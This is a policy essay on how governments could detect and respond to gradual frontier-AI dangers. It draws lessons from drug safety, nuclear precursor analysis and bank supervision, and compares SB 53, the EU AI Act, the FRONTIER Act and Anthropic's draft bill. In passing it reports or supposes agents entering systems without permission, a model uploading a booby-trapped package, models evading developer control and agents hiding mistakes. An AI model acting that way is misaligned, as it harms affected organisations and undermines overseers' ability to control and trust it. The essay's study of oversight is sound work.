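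Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, caused heart attacks, a much more familiar kind of harm. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, some of whom would have had heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug.

The PRR can miss this kind of harm too. Suppose heart attacks make up 2 percent of the reports on other drugs and 3 percent of those on a new painkiller. The PRR is 1.5, below the usual cut-off. But suppose also that a million people take the painkiller, and that 10,000 of them would have had heart attacks without it. If the painkiller raises that risk by half, it causes 5,000 more heart attacks.

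The warnings about Vioxx came mainly from controlled trials. In one trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, 0.4 percent of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The Food and Drug Administration added information about the risk to the label in 2002, but Merck didn't withdraw the drug until September 2004, when a trial against a placebo found about twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Jüni and colleagues combined the trials later that year and concluded that the evidence of risk had been sufficient by the end of 2000. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

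A gradual danger from AI could resemble Vioxx more than RotaShield. If agents became slightly more likely to make errors that people already make, such as deleting the wrong file or approving a bad payment, each error would look ordinary. Finding the increase would require comparing similar work done with and without the agents.

### Nuclear power: how close did it come?

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how close reported events came to damaging a reactor's core. Its staff screen the event reports that plants must file, then run the worrying events through computer models of the plant, as described in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

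For broken equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. As an invented example, suppose a plant's risk is normally 2 in 100,000 a year, and 6 in 100,000 while an emergency diesel generator is broken. If the generator stays broken for three months, the added probability is:

(6 − 2) × 10⁻⁵ × 0.25 = 10⁻⁵

If staff repair it within a week, the figure is only about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The figure therefore rises the longer the fault goes unnoticed. At the Catawba plant, a fault affecting a generator's ventilation lasted 274 days.

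The program has its own fixed cut-offs. The NRC calls a fault a precursor if it adds at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) to the probability of core damage, an important precursor at 10⁻⁴ and a significant one at 10⁻³. For events that disturb the plant, such as a sudden shutdown, the lowest cut-off varies by plant and can be higher. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 carried a risk of 6 in a million but didn't count as a precursor, because the cut-off there was 18 in a million. The NRC uses these cut-offs to decide what to track, but its staff keep examining reports whether or not any event crosses them.

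US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. The NRC analyzed 24 of them in detail and found nine accident precursors (Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). It identified a tenth precursor from an inspection finding about a fault that had no event report.

The program also finds risk where nobody did anything wrong. When a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the NRC found no failing by the operator that explained it. A separate analysis still put the added risk at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other. The program also checks whether two faults overlapped, because they may be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. The FAA's reviewers at Reagan National, by contrast, had looked mainly for broken rules.

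From 2015 to 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts the number of reactors at about 95, which works out to roughly one precursor for every 13 years of a reactor's operation. But two of the 74 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, which a simple count would not show.

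The series has also revealed a possible problem with emergency generators, which power the cooling systems when a plant loses outside electricity. Hunter reports 16 precursors in three years that involved generator failures, matching the program's record. The ten-year trend isn't statistically significant, so this could be chance. Still, the number of failures is a good reason to inspect generators more closely, which a single failure would not have been.

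### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

Signs had appeared for years. Staff had found boric acid on the lid during earlier shutdowns, and from 1999 filters and air coolers elsewhere in the building clogged with rust and acid. In 2001, after other plants had found cracks in similar equipment, the NRC asked for inspections by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse wait until the following February. The Government Accountability Office (2004) found that NRC inspectors had known of some of the signs but did not recognize their importance or fully pass them on.

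The precursor program eventually estimated the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, six times its cut-off for a significant event. It could make this estimate only after somebody had found the hole. Before then, the evidence consisted of dirty filters and routine cleaning, which staff treated as separate maintenance problems. Better calculations wouldn't have helped unless someone had been responsible for looking for a connection between them.

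### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

The same five conditions recur in these cases. Frontier AI meets some of them partly and none of them fully:

| Condition | Where it mattered | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable events | Reports of distracted crews | Agents produce vast records, but definitions of an incident differ |
| A known denominator | Reactor-years in nuclear power | Developers could count agent-hours, but SB 53 doesn't require it |
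| Protected reporters | Pilots' waivers | Some employees have protection; SB 53 gives companies no safe harbor |
| An independent analyst | NASA | Outside groups investigate, mostly on terms agreed with developers |
| A body able to act | Suspension of RotaShield | California has no power to halt a dangerous model |

One advantage AI developers have is that much of what an agent does leaves a written record, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. The old transcripts Anthropic searched were more like the radar data at Reagan National than the pilots' reports. After the collision, the NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. AI developers could likewise use one fixed definition to count how often their agents enter a system without permission.

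Such counts should go to analysts rather than set off an alarm each time. Air traffic controllers already get automatic alerts for possible collisions, and Homendy cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of them are nuisance alerts. Controllers who hear false alarms all day may respond more slowly to a real one.

Protection and independence would be easier to provide than authority. An agency that can't punish developers, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could take NASA's role and receive reports that companies would hesitate to send to a prosecutor. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* warns that if reports stay inside each company, organizations may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad or helps their competitors. Warnings can go unshared even without that temptation, as in 1974, when the airline kept its warning to itself and TWA's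 pilots repeated the mistake.

The NRC's probability estimates would be the hardest part to copy. Engineers know most of the steps that could lead a reactor core to overheat, and they have failure records for the pumps and generators involved. No one has a comparable model of how an AI incident could become a catastrophe, so a figure such as one in a million would be guesswork. Analysts could start by recording which safeguards failed and how many were left. By that measure, the booby-trapped package that Mythos 5 uploaded to a public registry was a closer call than it would have been if the developer's first safeguard had blocked it.

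### Few developers, fast change

NASA can keep a pilot who files a report anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots. There are about five frontier AI companies, so the details of an incident would often identify the developer even if its name were removed from the report. An agency could still conceal which employee had reported the incident.

A small number of companies also weakens comparisons between them. The PRR can show that one drug differs from the rest. But if a new training method made every company's agents more likely to hide their mistakes, reports of hidden mistakes would rise at every company and each company's ratio would stay near 1. Analysts would have to compare each company with its own past, using the same definitions throughout.

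Serious incidents may also be too rare to form a clear trend. A developer that averages four a year will have eight or more in about one year out of twenty by chance alone, so an analyst who saw eight couldn't be sure that anything had changed. By then the developer might also have replaced its main model more than once, as OpenAI did between July and September 2026. The NRC can look for trends over ten years because it studies mostly the same reactors throughout.

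But a flaw in a model is present in every copy of it, whereas a mistake by one flight crew reveals little about the next crew. A thorough investigation of one AI incident can therefore justify correcting thousands of agents, where aviation might need hundreds of reports to justify a similar change. An AI authority would do better to investigate the first few serious cases closely than to wait for a statistically significant trend, which might appear only after the company had retired the model.

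## Who decides to act when no trigger has been set?

Before the collision near Reagan National Airport, the FAA had radar data, pilots' reports and a proposal from air traffic controllers, but it did not move the helicopter route. An AI authority could be in the same position. Suppose a state office receives four quarterly summaries from one company, each describing slightly more trouble monitoring its internal agents. No law specifies what the office must do next. Its staff can write to the company, tell a superior or wait for the fifth summary, and waiting is the easiest choice to defend if nothing goes wrong.

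A fixed trigger settles in advance when to act. Without one, someone has to decide later, usually with incomplete evidence and under pressure from the company's lawyers. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about which is better, in a debate known as rules versus discretion.

### Rules and discretion

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the best-known case for rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defenses there, but once people have built houses, protecting them is sensible. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government ends up paying for levees even though it makes the best decision available at each step. A law against building there would have avoided the problem.

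Officials could face the same problem with AI. They might say no hospital or bank should depend on agents that nobody can supervise. Once many do, switching the agents off would cause great harm, so a sensible official would leave them on. A company that expects this has less reason to hold back, and may even protect itself from regulators by making its product hard to remove. A rule helps only if people believe officials will apply it. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies.

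In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow instead distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, legislators do this before anyone drives. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court does much of it afterwards. Rules take more work to write but are easier to follow and enforce, so they are worth writing for situations that arise often, while standards suit rare or varied ones.

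Suppose that a careful rule takes 2,000 hours of staff time to write, and that judging each case under a standard takes 100 hours longer than applying the rule. The rule saves time overall after 20 cases. Agents could well enter other organizations' systems 20 times in a year, so a rule for reporting such intrusions is probably worth the effort. An official might have to halt a frontier model only once in a decade, and for a reason nobody has thought of yet, so that decision calls for a standard.

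A standard also works better for events that lawmakers did not foresee. Lawyers could not agree whether the Hugging Face attack fitted SB 53's list of incidents. An official with a general power to respond to serious danger could have acted whether or not the attack was on a list, but only after deciding that the danger was serious enough.

### The threshold in an official's head

Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model for three months would cost society $200 million (C) and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion (L). If p is the probability of the disaster without the suspension, the expected loss from leaving the model alone is pL. An authority that cares only about the total cost should act when:

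pL > C, or p > C / L

Here C / L is 2 percent. An authority that waited until a disaster was more likely than not would act only once the risk was over 25 times as high.

If the official who decides suspends the model and the danger turns out to be imaginary, she may face a lawsuit, a hostile hearing and the end of her career. If she leaves it alone and nothing happens, nobody will notice. Suppose she counts this political cost as another $300 million. She may also underestimate every risk by half.

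| Official | Risk she must believe in before acting | True risk when she acts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighs only C and L | 2% | 2% |
| Adds the political cost | 5% | 5% |
| Is optimistic | 2% | 4% |
| Adds the political cost and is optimistic | 5% | 10% |

If the risk doubled every four months, it would take a little over nine months to grow from 2 percent to 10 percent, and that delay would add to the time officials spend reading reports. Bias can also make an official act too early. After a disaster somewhere else, she may fear blame for inaction so much that she counts the loss as $20 billion, and she would then act at 1 percent.

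All four officials in the table have a threshold for acting, although no law sets one. When a government declines to set a trigger, each decision-maker has to use her own. She may not know what it is, it may change with the political mood, and her successor may have a different one.

A published threshold would be visible but could still be wrong. For AI, nobody can estimate p to the nearest percentage point, and the loss, L, is hardly better known. If L could be anything from $1 billion to $100 billion, the right threshold could be anywhere from 20 percent to 0.2 percent.

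Cheaper measures make it easier to decide under uncertainty, because officials can justify them at a lower risk. Suppose officials could require human approval for some of the model's actions, which would cost $20 million and prevent half the loss. That would be worth doing once the risk reached 0.4 percent. Full suspension would be the better choice above 3.6 percent, where preventing the other $5 billion in losses justifies the extra $180 million cost. If officials could only suspend the model or do nothing, they should wait until the risk reached 2 percent.

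An official can also wait a month for better evidence. This is reasonable if a disaster is unlikely during that month and the evidence may settle the matter. But when a danger grows slowly, the same argument will be just as reasonable next month.

### What bank supervisors did

American bank supervisors have worked both with wide discretion and with a fixed trigger. In the 1980s, regulators kept many failing savings institutions open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which ties intervention to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer suffer any.

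Regulators use several capital ratios. In simplified form, these are the steps for capital as a share of total assets:

| Capital | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital and limits its growth |
| Below 3% | Regulators impose further measures, such as making the bank raise capital or replace its managers |
| 2% or less | Regulators take control of the bank within 90 days, unless they document why another course would work better |

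The Government Accountability Office studied the results in 2011. Among the banks that had gone through this process since 2008 because their capital fell, every one that failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. The losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as at failed banks that had not gone through it. Capital tends to fall only after loans have gone bad. Regulators still thought the process was useful because it pushed banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

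Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, without ever reaching the trigger. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, the unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. The rules let the bank leave those losses out when it calculated its capital, so its capital ratios looked healthy.

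Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not have to wait for its capital ratios to fall before acting. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr and published in April 2023, found that they had seen many of the bank's problems. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk from 2020 onward, but did not issue a formal finding on them until late 2022. In August 2022 they began preparing an enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

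The review describes supervisors much like the cautious official in the example. They kept gathering evidence as the bank grew, and staff spoke of pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion. Both pressures raise the level of risk at which a supervisor acts.

Bank regulation tied a firm response to a measure that changed too late. Supervisors had better information but no deadline for using it. An AI authority would start from a weaker position than bank supervisors, who had decades of data, staff who knew the banks from the inside and clear powers to intervene.

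### Powers that exist now

The California Legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The rest of the Act provides mostly for monitoring and assessing. Cal OES can read a report, pass it on and include it in a yearly summary. The Attorney General can also pass reports on, or sue a large developer for a civil penalty.

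The Attorney General can bring that lawsuit only if a developer violates the Act, however dangerous or harmless its model may be. If a company reports a serious danger accurately, on time and in line with its own framework, the Attorney General has no grounds to sue it under SB 53. The Act also blocks new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so local governments can't cover such cases.

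Older laws give Attorney General Bonta more room to act. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a judge decides afterwards whether the conduct was unreasonable. The judge could order changes that SB 53 does not provide for. But Bonta filed the case four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a court may take much longer to decide it.

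The European Commission has broader powers under the EU's AI Act, and enforcement is due to begin on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and may ask for access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt the Commission to act by issuing a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU.

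The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses may be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. This response trigger does not require a death toll, a dollar figure or imminent harm, so it suits a gradual danger better than anything in American law. However, the Commission does not have to act, and it has little power over a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California.

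The US government has already stopped a frontier model without a law written for the purpose. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, based on a Reuters report, says that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government used export controls. Access to two models stopped on June 12, the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and customers got the models back the next day. The government can evidently act quickly at its own discretion, but export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous wherever it runs.

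### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed proposal for a purpose-built power is *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

That phrase is the response trigger, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains as a present or impending catastrophic risk. The summary defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same scale of deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. The Secretary would have to show a risk of such an incident but would not have to wait for one to happen.

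An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
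4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or a week after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
5. Before it lapses, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
6. The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding on the facts as they then stand.

The Secretary could stop a model for at most 135 days before having to justify the decision again, and would have to lift the order earlier if the risk had passed. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, normally, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by renaming the product. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

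The bill also has a standing duty that could reveal slower changes. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate for both internal use and public release. Smaller developers would face lighter checks. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* explains that an auditor would certify that a large developer follows its framework, but only the very large developers would also have the adequacy of their practices judged.

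"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the same comparison as in the decision example, with the model's benefits in place of C, and the bill leaves the verifier to judge both. If new information later undermines a favorable report, the verifier must say so within seven days. A dozen small changes could together create that duty even if none would alone.

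The bill is weakest after the verifier has made its recommendations. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to them, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. If the verifier finds it inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent, the bill gives officials no clear power to order a fix. They can demand another assessment, and the public can read a redacted report. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, asked for more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

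When a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider issuing an order, but has no deadline and doesn't have to explain a refusal. The Secretary would report to Congress twice a year on orders issued, renewed and lifted. The bill doesn't require the report to mention referrals that didn't lead to an order.

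The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints. One critique is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add language on containing models and pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Democrats won both chambers in November, and Keith (2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*) expects Representative Frank Pallone to become the committee's chairman. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

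Politico reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws, widen incident reporting, and add audits of AI that helps build its successors. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that none of the bipartisan proposals to suspend dangerous systems has become law.

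### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft of its own. Under the draft, the government could block the release or use of a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster on SB 53's scale, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in losses. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

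Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill under which only the Commerce Department could act on an imminent risk. Even then, it could not shut a model down itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt it. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model. Registered evaluators would assess developers periodically and report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

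The draft therefore requires the government to persuade a judge before it acts, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it act first. A few days in court could matter a great deal if agents are spreading through other companies' networks, but they hardly matter for a danger that has been growing for a year. In that case, the word "imminent", which both proposals use, restricts officials far more.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident AI companies have disclosed so far has done damage on this scale. Officials might still have been able to act, because the test concerns the harm a model might do next. In July, Commerce might have argued that models which had just broken into one company could soon do far worse elsewhere. OpenAI would have replied that it had already contained them.

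Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak, in *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could answer that its draft is meant to be that law, and the question would then be whether the draft is strong. Outsiders can't judge that yet because Anthropic has not published the full text. The News International reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a rival bill on catastrophic risks.

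| Who decides | Response trigger | Strongest response | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | None; it must review developers' reports | Passing a report to another authority | In force |
| California Attorney General | A violation of SB 53 or another law | A penalty, or a court order under other laws | In force |
| European Commission | A breach of the AI Act, or serious concern about systemic risk | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Enforcement due since August 2026 |
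| Secretary of Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate suspension, including of internal use | Before a House committee; under revision |
| Federal judge at Commerce's request, under Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk above a set level of harm, from three causes | Suspension by court order | Private draft |

### Designs between a rule and a free choice

Legislators can leave the judgment to officials and still stop them from postponing it. The simplest way is to require decisions, with reasons, on fixed dates. Every six months, Commerce might have to choose between no action, further inquiry and a particular restriction for each of the largest developers. Officials who chose no action could record their estimates of the risk and the costs, confidentially if necessary. If they left a model alone at an estimated risk of 3 percent in January and 6 percent in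 July, an inspector could see that they were accepting more risk and ask why.

The FRONTIER Act already puts the verifier and the developer on such a timetable, and legislators would only have to add the Secretary. Officials might just repeat the same sentence about continued monitoring twice a year. Asking them specific questions, such as whether each weakness from the last report still exists, would make that harder.

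Under "comply or explain", whoever receives a recommendation must follow it or say why not. American transport law works roughly this way. The Department of Transportation must answer each NTSB safety recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal. Yet the FAA, which is part of that department, had left earlier recommendations undone before the Reagan National collision. Requiring an explanation makes a disagreement public, but somebody else has to be able to act when the explanation is bad.

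A stronger design is a measure that takes effect unless an official lifts it. The 90-day limit for banks with almost no capital works this way, because regulators who want to keep such a bank open have to document their reasons. In 1984, Congress similarly decided that companies would lose the right to bury untreated hazardous waste if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. The agency issued the last major set in May 1990, as the final deadline arrived.

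For AI, a modest limit could begin automatically if a verifier found a developer's response inadequate twice in a row. For example, the company might need human approval whenever its agents act on outside systems, until the Secretary lifted the limit in writing. Official inaction would then leave the safeguard on, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it leaves the model running. Automatic expiry suits a full suspension, which is expensive if it is a mistake. An automatic start is better suited to cheap measures, which in the decision example were worth taking at a risk of 0.4 percent. However, a verifier who knows that a bad report will restrict a paying client may write a milder one.

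In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their toughest governance model for protecting AI systems from theft and misuse lets regulators escalate from corrective action plans to rising penalties and then suspension. They expect it to provide the most security but also to burden companies the most. The FRONTIER Act lacks these intermediate steps for a danger that is real but not imminent.

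Legislators can also change who has to prove what. In ordinary civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If officials had to prove that a disaster would probably happen, they would need to show a probability above 50 percent, even where 2 percent justifies action. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring evidence of a material risk, but it does not define how small a risk can be material. The first court to hear a case would have to decide that under great pressure.

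In retaliation lawsuits, SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an employee has shown a connection between her report and the alleged retaliation. A similar rule could apply when a verifier finds that a company has materially weakened a safeguard. The company would then have to show that it had repaired the safeguard before expanding the model's use. Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so the law would have to require something achievable, such as a test showing that the monitoring system again misses no more than it did a year earlier.

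### Overreach and capture

Officials who can stop a company's main product can also use that power to threaten the company. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, four months before it forced the company to suspend its models. CNA's account does not show that the first dispute led to the second. But any company with such a history would want a judge to see the evidence before officials could suspend its models again, which helps to explain the design of Anthropic's draft.

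The FRONTIER Act gives developers less protection at the start. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer that earned $30 billion a year from the suspended model would lose about $3.7 billion in 45 days. Much of that money would go to competitors, so society would lose less than the company. But the company would fight over its full loss, which is one source of the political pressure that makes officials hesitate.

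The bill partly addresses this worry by setting time limits and requiring the government to lift an order once the risk has passed. It would also make these orders the only way the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would not clearly prevent officials from using export controls again if they gave a different reason.

The opposite fear is capture, in which companies come to control the people who oversee them. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, an opinion piece by a consultant, warns that companies writing their own rules tend to set standards they can meet. The figures in Anthropic's draft are weak evidence for this, because they match those in SB 53 and nearly match those in a bill from two elected representatives. The draft's procedure offers better evidence,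 because it recognizes fewer causes of harm than the FRONTIER Act and adds a judge, both of which make a suspension less likely. Neely expects the definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" to matter more than the headline numbers.

Discretion gives companies more chances to apply pressure, because they can lobby in private meetings each time a decision comes up, whereas lobbying against a rule happens once and mostly in public. But a rule that companies have weakened is harder to repair, because legislators must pass a new one.

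Verifiers face the same pressure. Both proposals let the developer pay them, although Anthropic's draft bars payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. It would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. That would let them write candidly without fear of being sued, but it would also remove a strong reason to be thorough, so the threat of losing their license would have to keep them careful.

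Most of the legal protections in these proposals guard against an unjustified suspension. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can demand a hearing, apply to have an order lifted and go to court. Someone who thinks the Secretary has wrongly refused to issue an order has no equivalent rights, and American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress could narrow this gap by letting a verifier or a state attorney general demand a written answer within 14 days, the same deadline the bill sets for the Secretary to answer a developer's request to lift an order.
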